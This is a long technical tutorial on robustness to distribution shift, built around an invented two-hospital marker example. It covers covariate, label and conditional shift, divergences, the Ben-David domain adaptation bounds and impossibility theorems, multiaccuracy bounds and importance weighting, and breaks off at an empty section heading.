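# Robustness to unseen distribution shift using unlabelled test data

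## Labelled training data, unlabelled test data and a shift of unknown kind

Distribution shift, or dataset shift, is a difference between the data used to build a predictive model and the data on which the model is later used. For example, a clinic may buy a diagnostic model developed on another clinic's patients, or a mail provider may give a new user a spam filter built from other people's mail. In such cases new inputs are usually plentiful, but their correct labels are missing because an expert would have to spend time providing them or because they become known only years later. The developer therefore has labelled examples from the old setting and unlabelled inputs from the new one, and must produce a predictor for the new setting or at least judge whether the old predictor is good enough.

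*An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (Kouw and Loog, 2018) describes a hospital that installs a new MRI scanner. Its images differ from those of other scanners because of its mechanical configuration, calibration, vendor and acquisition protocol, and a system built on the other scanners' images fails on them. Radiologists could annotate some of the new images, at some expense. The alternative is to use the new images without annotations.

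### Two hospitals and one marker

An input $x$ is the information a predictor receives about a case, and a label $y$ is the correct answer for that case. A predictor $h$ is a function that maps each $x$ to a guess $h(x)$. The training distribution $P$ gives the probability of every pair $(x,y)$ in the setting that supplied the labelled data, and the test distribution $Q$ gives the same probabilities in the setting where the predictor is used. Much of the literature writes "source" and "target" for training and test. Unlabelled test data are inputs from $Q$ whose labels are unknown.

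In an invented example, the input is a single binary marker, such as the result of a blood test, and the label is whether the patient has a particular disease. At the training hospital, 20% of patients carry the marker. Of these carriers, 60% have the disease, compared with 10% of the other patients. At the test hospital, 40% of patients carry the marker, and doctors have not yet diagnosed anyone.

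| | Training: disease | Training: no disease | Training: all | Test: all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marker | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| No marker | 0.08 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| All | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The four inner cells for the training hospital are $P$. For the test hospital, the four inner cells are unknown and only the row totals are available. The label is random even for a given input, since only some carriers are ill. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) also uses a distribution of labels at each input, to allow for hidden causes and noise in the labels.

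### Why a low training error does not carry over

A loss $\ell(h(x),y)$ puts a number on each mistake, and the risk of a predictor is its expected loss:

$$R_P(h)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,[\ell(h(x),y)],\qquad R_Q(h)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\,[\ell(h(x),y)].$$

With 0-1 loss, which counts 1 for a wrong guess and 0 for a right one, the risk is the error rate. In the training hospital, the rule "disease if and only if marker" is wrong for healthy carriers (8% of patients) and for ill patients without the marker (another 8%), so its risk is 16%. This is the lowest risk among the four rules that one binary marker allows. The next best rule, which predicts that everybody is healthy, has a risk of 20%.

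In practice nobody knows $P$ exactly, and training minimises the average loss over $n$ recorded cases, the empirical risk $\hat R_P(h)$. Learning theory gives a good reason for doing so. Suppose that the $n$ cases are independent draws from $P$ and that the developer picks $h$ from a finite collection $H$. Then, as Kouw and Loog set out, with probability at least $1-\delta$

$$R_P(h)-\hat R_P(h)\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\left(\log|H|+\log\frac{2}{\delta}\right)}.$$

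For the four marker rules, 10,000 patient records and $\delta=0.05$, the right-hand side is about 0.016, so the true error rate in the training hospital is at most 1.6 percentage points above the rate in the records. A million records would reduce this margin to 0.16 points.

$Q$ does not occur anywhere in this inequality. The guarantee covers future cases from the same distribution as the records, so more records from the training hospital make $R_P$ more certain and add nothing about $R_Q$. For the marker rule one can write down exactly what $R_Q$ depends on:

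$$R_Q(h)=0.4\,\bigl(1-Q(\text{disease}\mid\text{marker})\bigr)+0.6\;Q(\text{disease}\mid\text{no marker}).$$

The two disease rates in this formula are those of the test hospital. Using the training hospital's 60% and 10% assumes that the rates are the same at both hospitals, and every adaptation method needs an assumption of some kind.

### Covariate, label and conditional shift

A joint distribution factors in two ways, $p(x,y)=p(x)\,p(y\mid x)=p(y)\,p(x\mid y)$. The two most common assumptions about shift each hold a different conditional factor fixed.

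Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes, $Q(x)\neq P(x)$, while the probability of each label given the input stays the same, $Q(y\mid x)=P(y\mid x)$. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and deployed at night. The images differ in contrast and brightness, but the same objects still count as cars.

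Under label shift, the frequencies of the labels change but the distribution of inputs for each label stays the same: $Q(y)\neq P(y)$ and $Q(x\mid y)=P(x\mid y)$. *Survival analysis under label shift* (2025) uses the example of an infectious disease outbreak. Data from the first weeks contain many infections and later data fewer, because preventive measures have worked, but an infected person shows the same clinical picture in both periods.

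Conditional shift means that $Q(y\mid x)\neq P(y\mid x)$, whether or not the input distribution also changes. For example, the same fever most likely indicates influenza in one country and malaria in another. Many authors call this concept shift, though some reserve that name for cases where the input distribution stays the same. *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (2019) excludes conditional shift on the ground that handling it requires labelled data from both distributions.

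Which assumption is plausible depends a good deal on whether the input causes the label or the label causes the input. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, calls covariate shift the natural assumption when the input causes the label. The 2019 review pairs label shift with the opposite direction, in which one predicts a cause from its effects. The hospital example leaves the direction open, and the unlabelled test results would look the same in both cases. If the marker is a gene variant that makes people ill, carriers should run the same risk in both hospitals, which is covariate shift. If it is a protein that diseased tissue releases, ill patients should test positive equally often in both hospitals, which is label shift.

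The definitions can also overlap. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) points out that covariate shift, as usually defined, leaves open what happens to $p(y)$ and $p(x\mid y)$, except that they cannot both stay fixed, because together they determine the distribution of inputs. If the marker determined the diagnosis with certainty, a rise in the share of carriers would be both covariate shift and label shift. With the imperfect marker in the example, it cannot be both. If the disease rates stay at 60% and 10% while the share of carriers doubles, the proportion of carriers among the ill rises from 60% to 80%, which label shift rules out.

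*Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) attributes the popularity of these two assumptions to their intuitive appeal and manageable computation, but notes the criticism that neither alone is enough for common adaptation tasks. According to *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024), changes in the inputs prevail in computer vision, where human annotators label different images consistently, whereas conditional shift prevails in tabular data because of missing variables and hidden confounders.

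A missing variable can cause this. Suppose that 80% of older carriers and 20% of younger carriers have the disease in both hospitals, and that neither hospital records age. If two thirds of the carriers in the training hospital are older, the disease rate among its carriers is 60%, as in the table. If only one third of the carriers in the test hospital are older, the rate there is 40%. If age were recorded, the change among carriers would be covariate shift, because the disease rate within each age group is the same in both hospitals. Without age, the developer faces conditional shift. Whether a shift is a covariate shift therefore depends on which inputs are recorded, and a hospital that records only one marker has a weak basis for claiming that it is.

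### When the test inputs become available

The test hospital may hand over its marker results before the developer trains anything. The developer then knows about the 40% and can choose or correct a method accordingly. This setting is called unsupervised domain adaptation. It covers the new MRI scanner if the hospital can collect a batch of scans before relying on the system.

In other cases the model is already running when the inputs arrive. Test-time adaptation changes a trained model during use, based on the unlabelled inputs it receives. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes versions that adjust all of a neural network's parameters, only small added modules, or only the normalisation layers, which rescale the network's internal signals. This setting is harder because the model must make a prediction for the first patient before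 it has a useful sample of $Q$. After 25 patients the observed share of carriers still has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, and the true share may drift in the meantime.

Sometimes no test inputs are available, as when a manufacturer builds one model for hospitals that have not yet ordered it. The developer can then only choose a set of test distributions to guard against and pick the predictor with the smallest worst-case risk over that set. This approach is called distributionally robust optimisation.

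### Four ways to measure the distance between distributions

Describing such a set, or saying how far the test hospital is from the training hospital, requires a divergence, which is a number that measures how far apart two distributions are. Four divergences recur in the literature, and the formulas below follow *On choosing and bounding probability metrics* (Gibbs and Su, 2002). Lower-case $p$ and $q$ are the probabilities under $P$ and $Q$. For continuous inputs, they are densities, and integrals replace the sums. The numerical values compare only the marker's probabilities, which are 0.2 and 0.8 in the training hospital and 0.4 and 0.6 in the test hospital.

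Total variation is the largest difference in probability that the two distributions give to any one event $A$:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)=\sup_A|P(A)-Q(A)|=\tfrac12\sum_x|p(x)-q(x)|.$$

Total variation lies between 0 and 1, and for the marker it is 0.2. *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances* (2026) stresses that it ignores how far the probability would have to move. Because "the predictor errs" is an event, the error rates of a fixed predictor under $P$ and $Q$ can differ by at most the total variation between the two joint distributions of $x$ and $y$. The test inputs reveal only the distance between the marker distributions, and that 0.2 is a lower limit on the distance between the joint distributions.

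The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence averages the logarithm of the probability ratio:

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)=\sum_x q(x)\log\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}.$$

For the marker, KL is 0.105 with natural logarithms, and 0.092 if $P$ and $Q$ are swapped, since KL is not symmetric. KL is infinite if $Q$ gives any probability to an input that $P$ never produces, however closely that input resembles the old ones. When KL is finite, it bounds total variation through Pinsker's inequality, $\mathrm{TV}\le\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$, which *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) uses to relate several such measures. In the marker example, the bound is 0.229 and the true total variation is 0.2.

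The chi-square divergence squares the differences and divides by the training probability:

$$\chi^2(Q\,\|\,P)=\sum_x\frac{(q(x)-p(x))^2}{p(x)}.$$

Here it is 0.25. Like KL, it becomes infinite where the supports fail to overlap and ignores how similar inputs are. It equals the variance, under $P$, of the ratio $q(x)/p(x)$, which is 2 for carriers and 0.75 for everyone else, so a few very large ratios are enough to make it very large. Gibbs and Su warn that authors differ in the order of its arguments, so the order is worth checking before comparing two papers. Exchanging $P$ and $Q$ for the same two hospitals changes the value to 0.17.

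The Wasserstein distance is the least average distance over which one must move probability to turn $P$ into $Q$:

$$W(P,Q)=\inf_{J}\;\mathbb{E}_{(X,X')\sim J}\,[d(X,X')],$$

where $J$ ranges over all joint distributions that have $P$ and $Q$ as their marginals and $d$ is a distance between inputs. It ignores every difference between inputs that $d$ does not register, so it needs a $d$ that means something for the task. If carrying and not carrying the marker lie 1 apart, $W$ is 0.2, the same as total variation, and this is no accident, because total variation is the Wasserstein distance for a $d$ that puts any two different inputs exactly 1 apart.

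The same shift can be large under one measure and small under another. Suppose that the training hospital records temperatures to one decimal place, and that an otherwise identical hospital has a thermometer that adds 0.01 degrees to every reading. No value occurs in both data sets, so total variation is 1, its maximum, and the KL and chi-square divergences are infinite. The Wasserstein distance is only 0.01 degrees, which is obviously the more sensible measure for a doctor. It is less clearly sensible for images, because the distance between pixels can be large for two scans of the same patient and small for two scans that call for different diagnoses.

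### How the question entered AI safety

In 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, selected 37 research teams for its first AI safety grants. It announced the grants on 1 July and planned to award about 7 million dollars, funded by Elon Musk and the Open Philanthropy Project, with most projects starting by September (Kumar, 2015, *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*).

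One of the grants, of $255,160, went to Percy Liang, a computer scientist at Stanford. In his proposal, published on the Future of Life Institute's page *Predictable AI via Failure Detection and Robustness*, he objected that existing methods handle "a single specified set of testing conditions". He wanted to use minimax optimisation to learn models that suit any target distribution within a "safe" family, and to add tests during operation that detect when the assumptions fail and trigger a fallback. The abstract does not specify how to set the boundary of the family; one way is to set a maximum divergence. In May 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a further $1,337,600 over four years for work on AI safety and alignment by Liang and three graduate students, according to its page *Stanford University — Support for Percy Liang*.

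Brian Ziebart of the University of Illinois at Chicago, who held a grant from the same 2015 programme, was concerned about overconfidence. An interview, Future of Life Institute's *How AI Handles Uncertainty*, uses illustrative percentages to describe an image detector that recognises 80% of objects by day and perhaps 40% on a rainy night, but still makes strong predictions. In his project summary, published in Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*, Ziebart proposed to prepare for the worst that the new data could be while still agreeing with past observations. In the technical abstract, he applied this to prediction under covariate shift, with a separate penalty for each kind of mistake.

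## What unlabelled test data cannot tell you

At the test hospital, 40% of patients carry the marker, and no patient has been diagnosed yet. Assuming either covariate shift or label shift lets us use this number to fill in a full table of test patients by marker and diagnosis. The two assumptions give different tables, and we cannot tell from the marker results which is right.

### Two readings of the same marker results

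Under covariate shift, the disease rates from the training hospital still hold: 60% among carriers and 10% among everyone else. The share of ill patients and the error rate of the rule "disease if and only if marker" follow directly:

$$Q(\text{disease})=0.4\times0.6+0.6\times0.1=0.30,\qquad R_Q(h)=0.4\times0.4+0.6\times0.1=0.22.$$

Under label shift, what carries over from the training hospital is instead the share of carriers among ill patients, $0.12/0.20=60\%$, and among healthy patients, $0.08/0.80=10\%$. (These equal the disease rates above only because that hospital has as many carriers as ill patients.) If $\pi$ is the unknown share of ill patients in the test hospital, the carriers must add up to 40%:

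$$0.6\,\pi+0.1\,(1-\pi)=0.4\quad\Rightarrow\quad\pi=0.60.$$

The rule then misclassifies ill patients without the marker, who make up $0.6\times0.4=0.24$ of all patients, and healthy patients with it, who make up $0.4\times0.1=0.04$, so its error rate is 28%.

| | Covariate shift: disease | Covariate shift: no disease | Label shift: disease | Label shift: no disease | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
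| Marker | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.40 |
| No marker | 0.06 | 0.54 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| All | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.00 |

Both readings have the same row totals, so any list of marker results is equally probable under both. An algorithm given the training records and the marker results therefore has the same information in both cases and must return the same answer. Adding marker results from any number of patients would not change this.

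Many other tables also fit the marker results, which don't determine either disease rate in the earlier formula for $R_Q(h)$. The rule's error can therefore be anything from 0 to 1. The best choice of rule also depends on the missing rates. Under both readings in the table, the marker rule is the best of the four possible rules. But if a hidden difference in age has lowered the disease rate among carriers to 40%, as in the earlier example, and the rate among other patients is still 10%, the marker rule has an error of 30%, compared with 22% for the rule "everybody is healthy".

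Which reading is correct can matter even though both favour the same rule. A doctor who scans anyone with a disease risk above 20% would scan no non-carriers under covariate shift, where their risk is 10%, but all of them under label shift, where it is 40%.

A few labels would distinguish covariate shift from label shift here, which even a million marker results cannot do. If doctors examined 20 randomly chosen carriers, they should find about 12 ill under covariate shift and about 18 under label shift. If they settle on label shift when at least 16 are ill, they will be wrong about 5% of the time whichever reading is true. This test only separates these two readings and gives little information about the other tables.

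### The classical bound, term by term

One can still bound the test error by a sum of terms and ask which of them the available data determine. The best-known bound of this kind goes back to work that Shai Ben-David, John Blitzer and colleagues began in 2006. Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, gives a standard form of it, for any predictor $h$ and any class $H$ of candidate rules:

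$$R_Q(h)\;\le\;R_P(h)+\lambda+\mathrm{disc}_h(P,Q).$$

The first term is the training error. The joint error $\lambda$ is the smallest sum of training and test error that any one rule in the class reaches:

$$\lambda=\min_{f\in H}\bigl[R_P(f)+R_Q(f)\bigr].$$

The discrepancy is the largest increase, from training to test inputs, in how often $h$ disagrees with some rule in the class:

$$\mathrm{disc}_h(P,Q)=\max_{f\in H}\bigl(\Pr_Q[h(x)\neq f(x)]-\Pr_P[h(x)\neq f(x)]\bigr).$$

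To prove the bound, let $f^*$ be the rule that reaches the joint error. When $h$ is wrong about a test patient, either $f^*$ is wrong too or $h$ and $f^*$ disagree, so $R_Q(h)\le R_Q(f^*)+\Pr_Q[h\neq f^*]$. Their disagreement rate on test inputs exceeds their disagreement rate on training inputs by at most the discrepancy. When $h$ and $f^*$ disagree about a training patient, at least one of them is wrong, so $\Pr_P[h\neq f^*]\le R_P(h)+R_P(f^*)$. Adding these three inequalities gives the bound.

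For the marker rule, the training error is 0.16. Under covariate shift the same rule also reaches the joint error, which is $0.16+0.22=0.38$; the next best rule, "everybody is healthy", has $0.20+0.30=0.50$. The discrepancy comes from comparing the marker rule with "everybody is healthy". They disagree about carriers only, and carriers rise from 20% to 40% of patients, which gives 0.20. Altogether,

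$$0.16+0.38+0.20=0.74,$$

against a true error of 0.22. Under label shift the joint error is $0.16+0.28=0.44$ and the bound is 0.80, against a true error of 0.28.

These bounds are very loose. The bound counts the training error of the marker rule twice, once by itself and once inside the joint error, and adds a discrepancy that comes from a rule nobody would use. If the two hospitals were identical, the discrepancy would be zero, but the bound would still be $0.16+0.32=0.48$, three times the true error. With an imperfect marker, no choice of rule makes the joint error small.

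### Which terms the data determine

Labelled training records give the training error. The discrepancy can be estimated from inputs alone because it compares predictions with other predictions. *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual procedure for a symmetric version, which takes the largest change in disagreement over all pairs of rules in the class. One trains a classifier to tell training inputs from test inputs, adds its error rates on the two samples, and subtracts the sum from 1. In the hospital example, the best such classifier guesses "test hospital" for every carrier. It misclassifies 20% of the training patients and 60% of the test patients, so the discrepancy is again $1-0.8=0.20$.

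The estimate has a sampling error. For $m$ inputs from each distribution, the bound in Redko and colleagues' survey adds

$$4\sqrt{\frac{2V\log(2m)+\log(2/\delta)}{m}},$$

where $V$ is the VC dimension of the class, the largest number of inputs that its rules can label in every possible way. The four marker rules have $V=2$. With 10,000 patients from each hospital and $\delta=0.05$, this margin is 0.26, larger than the discrepancy itself. For a single binary marker the formula is far too cautious: the difference between two observed shares of carriers has a standard error of about 0.006 at that sample size. The formula is needed for inputs such as images, where nobody can simply count. Computation can be a further obstacle, since estimating discrepancies can be intractable even for simple classes, as Stavropoulos notes.

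Under covariate shift, the total variation between the joint distributions equals that between the input distributions, here 0.2, so the test error can rise by at most 0.2, to 0.36. This bound is much tighter than 0.74, but it requires covariate shift to hold exactly. Redko and colleagues also point out that total variation cannot be estimated from finite samples for arbitrary distributions. The discrepancy can be estimated because it considers only the differences that rules in the class can detect. A richer class detects more of them, which raises the discrepancy, but the joint error is then minimised over more rules, so it cannot rise.

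The joint error contains $R_Q(f)$ and therefore needs test labels. In the hospital example, the marker results allow any joint error from 0.16, if all carriers and no other patients are ill, to 0.98, if 45% of carriers and all other patients are ill. The bound therefore ranges from 0.52 to well above 1. A developer who assumes covariate shift can calculate the joint error, as above, but the same assumption gives the test error of 0.22 directly, so the bound is unnecessary. The bound is more useful to someone who has reason to believe that some rule in the class works well in both places but does not know which one. A radiologist might believe this about two scanners because radiologists read the images from both.

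### The impossibility theorems

A better algorithm might avoid the unmeasurable term, for instance by using the test inputs during training. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) examines what any algorithm can achieve from labelled training data and unlabelled test data. It considers three assumptions: covariate shift, a small distance between the two input distributions (the symmetric discrepancy, up to a factor of 2), and a small joint error. It defines an assumption as sufficient if some learner, given large enough samples, comes arbitrarily close to the best test error in the class with high probability. The sample sizes may depend on the desired accuracy, but the same sizes must work for every pair of distributions that satisfies the assumption.

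By the classical bound, plain training on the labelled data is good enough when the distance and the joint error are both small, even without covariate shift. Covariate shift combined with only one of these two assumptions is not enough. In either case, there are input distributions such that, for every learner and all sample sizes, some labelling of the inputs satisfies the assumptions and gives the learner a test error of at least 1/2 with probability at least 1/2.

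The proof for the case where the distance is small but the joint error need not be uses inputs on a line and rules that predict 1 below some cut-off and 0 above it. The inputs are a long row of closely spaced, numbered points. All training inputs fall on odd-numbered points and have the label 0, and all test inputs fall on even-numbered points. Two cut-off rules disagree on an interval, and every interval contains almost equal shares of the odd and even points, so the distance between the distributions is tiny. In one possible world, all even-numbered points have the label 0, and in another they all have the label 1. No point occurs in both distributions, so covariate shift holds in both worlds. The learner gets the same data in both, and whatever it predicts for a test point is wrong in exactly one of them. Its error rates in the two worlds therefore add up to 1, so in at least one world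 its error rate is at least one half, which is no better than random guessing.

These worlds differ in their joint error. If the even points have the label 0, a single cut-off labels everything correctly and the joint error is 0. If they have the label 1, every cut-off that fits the test points fails on the training points, and the joint error is close to 1. A learner that could justifiably assume a small joint error would therefore predict 0 for the even points.

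### Two tasks that look the same to a reweighting method

For the other theorem, Ben-David and colleagues start from a pair of tasks. The pair also shows what can happen to reweighting, which gives more weight to training examples that resemble the test inputs. Suppose the training inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, with the label 0 between 0.85 and 0.95 and the label 1 everywhere else. All test inputs lie between 0.95 and 1. The rules are cut-offs, as before.

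Plain training chooses the cut-off 0.85 because it misclassifies only the top 5% of training inputs, while predicting 1 everywhere would misclassify 10%. The resulting model therefore predicts 0 for every test input. Reweighting concentrates on the training examples above 0.95, which are all labelled 1, so it predicts 1 for every test input.

| | Plain training: test error | Reweighting: test error | Joint error |
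|---|---|---|---|
| All test labels are 1 | 100% | 0% | 0.10 |
| All test labels are 0 | 0% | 100% | 0.05 |

Both rows have the same labelled training data and unlabelled test data, and both have a small joint error. A developer therefore cannot determine from the available data whether reweighting will make the predictor much better or much worse.

The lower row breaks covariate shift, because inputs above 0.95 have the label 1 in training and 0 in the test. The proof repairs this by taking training inputs in that interval from the odd points and test inputs from the even points. Covariate shift then holds in both rows, and the learner still cannot distinguish the rows.

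Most users of covariate shift also require that every possible test input can occur in training. Ben-David and colleagues note that this repair can meet that requirement if the missing points are given a very small training probability. The phenomenon doesn't change, because a sample of any fixed size would probably still miss those points. How much this matters in practice depends on how often inputs recur. Covariate shift is a powerful assumption for carrier status, because the 10,000 training records include about 2,000 carriers. If it holds, the disease rate among the test hospital's carriers is known to within a few percentage points. No two MRI scans are identical, however, so covariate shift has no testable or usable consequence for scans until one also assumes that similar scans have similar label probabilities. Practical applications often depend heavily on this second assumption,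 which the name "covariate shift" tends to hide.

### When unlabelled inputs do help

The impossibility theorems concern the worst case, so test inputs can still be useful. In the upper row of the table, using them reduces the error from 100% to 0% because they show which labelled examples matter.

Under covariate shift, unlabelled test data can also reduce the number of labelled examples a learner needs, as Ben-David and Urner (2012) show in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*. The total number of examples needed still grows without limit as the set of possible inputs grows, even with strong assumptions about how the training and test distributions are related and with a rule in a small class that labels the test distribution correctly. But in some settings, most of these examples can be unlabelled test inputs. The learner then needs only as many labelled training examples as it would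 without shift, a number that depends on the VC dimension and not on the number of possible inputs. This is useful for a hospital with an archive of unread scans. The benefit arises from the shift. Without one, unlabelled data cannot improve the guarantees on sample size unless one makes very strong assumptions, according to *Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help?* (Ben-David, Lu and Pál, 2008).

Dong, Liu and Mao (2025), in *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, object to the worst-case view because rare, hard cases dominate it. They assume covariate shift, and that the training input distribution, the test input distribution and the true labelling rule are drawn from a joint prior that the learner knows. The best learner then computes the probability of each labelling rule given the labelled training sample and the unlabelled test sample, and predicts for each input the label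 with the highest total probability across these rules.

What remains uncertain after this calculation limits every learner. If $U$ is the average entropy, in bits, of the label at a test input given both samples, and there are $k>2$ possible labels, then the expected error of any learner is at least

$$\frac{U-1}{\log_2(k-1)}.$$

With ten labels and two bits of remaining uncertainty, that is about 32%. Replacing the average over the test distribution with an average over the test sample gives a version that needs no further knowledge of the test distribution.

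Dong and colleagues give an example that is very favourable to unlabelled data. Training inputs lie on a vertical line segment centred at the origin. Test inputs lie on a parallel segment one unit to the right, at an unknown height, and the true boundary between the labels is the line through the two centres. A single labelled training point away from the centre shows which side of the boundary has which label, and the test inputs reveal the height of their segment and hence the slope of the boundary. With enough test inputs, the learner makes no mistakes. Yet the two segments do not overlap, and the task looks hard or impossible by every standard measure they compare.

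Of two tasks, the one closer to the training data can also be the harder one. In another of their examples, the inputs lie on a circle and the boundary is a line through its centre. Labels from one quarter of the circle determine the labels on the opposite quarter, because opposite points have opposite labels. On the adjacent quarter, which is closer, even the best learner has an average error of 12.5%.

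These examples are consistent with the impossibility theorems because the prior provides the link between inputs and labels that the data lack. In the segments example, the learner knows beforehand that the boundary runs through the middle of the test inputs, but the hospital has no such knowledge. Suppose a statistician thinks covariate shift and label shift are equally likely, and that a 40% carrier rate is equally likely under both. Seeing the marker results then leaves the odds equal. Outside knowledge could change them. If a regional survey had found that about a third of similar patients have the disease, the 60% rate that label shift implies would be hard to believe.

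### A sharper bound, and what remains of it

The usual way to apply the classical bound is to pick the rule with the smallest training error. The guarantee is then the smallest training error plus the joint error plus the discrepancy. Stavropoulos shows that the smallest training error can go. His replacement, the shift multiaccuracy error, compares $h$ with every rule $f$ in the class at once:

$$\mathrm{SMAE}(h)=\max_{f\in H}\bigl(\Pr_Q[h(x)\neq f(x)]-R_P(f)\bigr).$$

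If this is small, $h$ disagrees with each rule on the test inputs hardly more often than that rule was wrong in training. A rule that did well in training must then agree with $h$ on most test inputs. The definition involves training labels and test inputs but no test labels, so a developer can estimate it and even minimise it. It leads to the bound

$$R_Q(h)\le\mathrm{SMAE}(h)+\lambda.$$

The proof is shorter than the classical one and does not use the training error of $h$. As before, $R_Q(h)$ is at most $R_Q(f^*)+\Pr_Q[h\neq f^*]$. By definition, this disagreement probability is at most $R_P(f^*)+\mathrm{SMAE}(h)$, and the two errors of $f^*$ add up to the joint error.

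One way to make the new term small is to start by reducing the same quantity on the training inputs, called the multiaccuracy error after a notion from algorithmic fairness research. Known algorithms can bring this error close to zero by repeatedly running an ordinary learning algorithm, though the resulting predictor may have to be randomised. The shift multiaccuracy error exceeds the multiaccuracy error by at most the discrepancy, so the guarantee becomes joint error plus discrepancy, up to a small remainder.

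In the hospital example, a suitable randomised predictor announces "disease" for 60% of carriers and 10% of other patients, chosen at random. Its announcements have the same distribution as the true labels of the training hospital, so every rule disagrees with it exactly as often as with those labels, and its multiaccuracy error is zero. On the test inputs, the largest excess comes from "everybody is healthy", which disagrees with the predictor about $0.4\times0.6+0.6\times0.1=30\%$ of patients and had a training error of 20%. The shift multiaccuracy error is 0.10, and under covariate shift the bound is $0.10+0.38=0.48$. The true error is

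$$0.4\,(2\times0.6\times0.4)+0.6\,(2\times0.1\times0.9)=0.30,$$

because the predictor and the patient's condition vary independently for a given marker result.

| Predictor | Reading | Classical bound | Sharper bound | True error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marker rule | Covariate shift | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.22 |
| Marker rule | Label shift | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.28 |
| Randomised | Covariate shift | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
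| Randomised | Label shift | 0.78 | 0.54 | 0.42 |

The randomised predictor has the better guarantee but the higher error under both readings. Minimising the shift multiaccuracy error directly sharpens this contrast. The minimum, 0.02, is achieved by a predictor that predicts "disease" for 55% of carriers and for nobody else. Under covariate shift, its bound is 0.40 and its true error is about 0.26, still above the marker rule's 0.22. A developer who wants few errors would therefore deploy a different predictor here from one who wants a small provable limit on errors.

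The joint error stays in the bound because it accounts for the effect of the unknown test labels. Stavropoulos proves that the shift multiaccuracy error is the smallest constant that, added to the joint error, bounds the test error for every possible labelling of the test inputs. For the marker rule that constant is 0.20, and the bound is exact if all patients in the test hospital are healthy. The rule would then be wrong about every carrier, a test error of 0.40. The joint error would be 0.20, because predicting that everybody is healthy was wrong for 20% of training patients and would be right for every test patient.

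Stavropoulos also leaves the training distribution unchanged, whereas earlier methods reweighted it to reduce the discrepancy. Reweighting changes the joint error too, by an amount nobody can observe. In the cut-off example with test labels of 0, reweighting removes the discrepancy entirely but raises the joint error from 0.05 to 1.

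## Reweighting for one assumed shift

A developer who is willing to assume covariate shift or label shift can correct for it by importance weighting, which means multiplying the loss on each training example by the ratio of its test probability to its training probability. Under covariate shift, this importance weight depends only on the input, $w(x)=q(x)/p(x)$, and for every predictor $h$

$$\mathbb{E}_P\bigl[w(x)\,\ell(h(x),y)\bigr]=\sum_{x,y}p(x)\,p(y\mid x)\,\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\,\ell(h(x),y)=\sum_{x,y}q(x)\,p(y\mid x)\,\ell(h(x),y)=R_Q(h).$$

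The last step replaces $p(y\mid x)$ by $q(y\mid x)$, which is exactly what covariate shift permits.

In the hospital example, carriers have weight $0.4/0.2=2$ and other patients have weight $0.6/0.8=0.75$. Carriers whom the marker rule misclassifies make up 8% of all training patients, and so do the other patients it misclassifies. Its weighted error is therefore $2\times0.08+0.75\times0.08=0.22$, which matches the test error calculated earlier under covariate shift.

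### Estimating the ratio

With one binary marker, the developer can count carriers in both hospitals and divide. Scans or long patient records hardly ever repeat, so counting fails, and the usual substitute is a classifier that tells training inputs from test inputs. Let $c(x)$ be the probability, according to this classifier, that $x$ came from the test hospital. With $n$ training inputs and $m$ test inputs,

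$$w(x)=\frac{n}{m}\cdot\frac{c(x)}{1-c(x)}.$$

For example, suppose the data cover 10,000 patients from each of the two hospitals. Of these 20,000 patients, 6,000 are carriers, 4,000 of them from the test hospital. For carriers, $c$ is 2/3 and the weight is 2. For the other 14,000 patients, $c$ is 3/7 and the weight is 0.75.

This classifier has to give accurate probabilities, which is harder than telling the hospitals apart. If it estimates $c(x)$ as 0.995 when the correct value is 0.99, the weight rises from 99 to 199. Logistic regression is a common choice of classifier for this purpose, but Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) object in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* that the weights it produces are not guaranteed to be correct.

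Kernel mean matching needs no such classifier. It describes each input by features $\phi(x)$ and looks for non-negative weights that make the weighted average of the training features match the average of the test features:

$$\min_{w\ge0}\;\Bigl\|\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i\,\phi(x_i)-\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}\phi(x'_j)\Bigr\|^2.$$

If the features only record whether a patient carries the marker, carriers must make up 40% of the weighted training data, which again gives the weights 2 and 0.75. A kernel, a function that scores how similar two inputs are, lets the method match a very large number of features without computing each one. The method then needs the similarity of every pair of training inputs, and its running time grows with the cube of the number of inputs. Lipton and colleagues could run a version for label shift on at most about 8,000 examples.

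### What the weights change in training

The developer then trains by minimising the weighted average loss. In the hospital example, the weighting does not change which rule is chosen. The four rules cover every possible function of the marker, and the weights multiply all losses for carriers by one number and all losses for other patients by another, so the best guess for each group stays the same.

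Weights matter when a model has to compromise between inputs. A model that must give every patient the same disease probability would settle on 20% without weights and 30% with them. Similarly, the weights determine where a straight line follows a curve closely and where it misses. When the model can represent the true relationship, however, ordinary maximum likelihood without weights is the best choice for large samples. Hidetoshi Shimodaira, who proposed the weighting method in 2000, already gave this warning, as Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021) recall in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*

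### When a few records carry most of the weight

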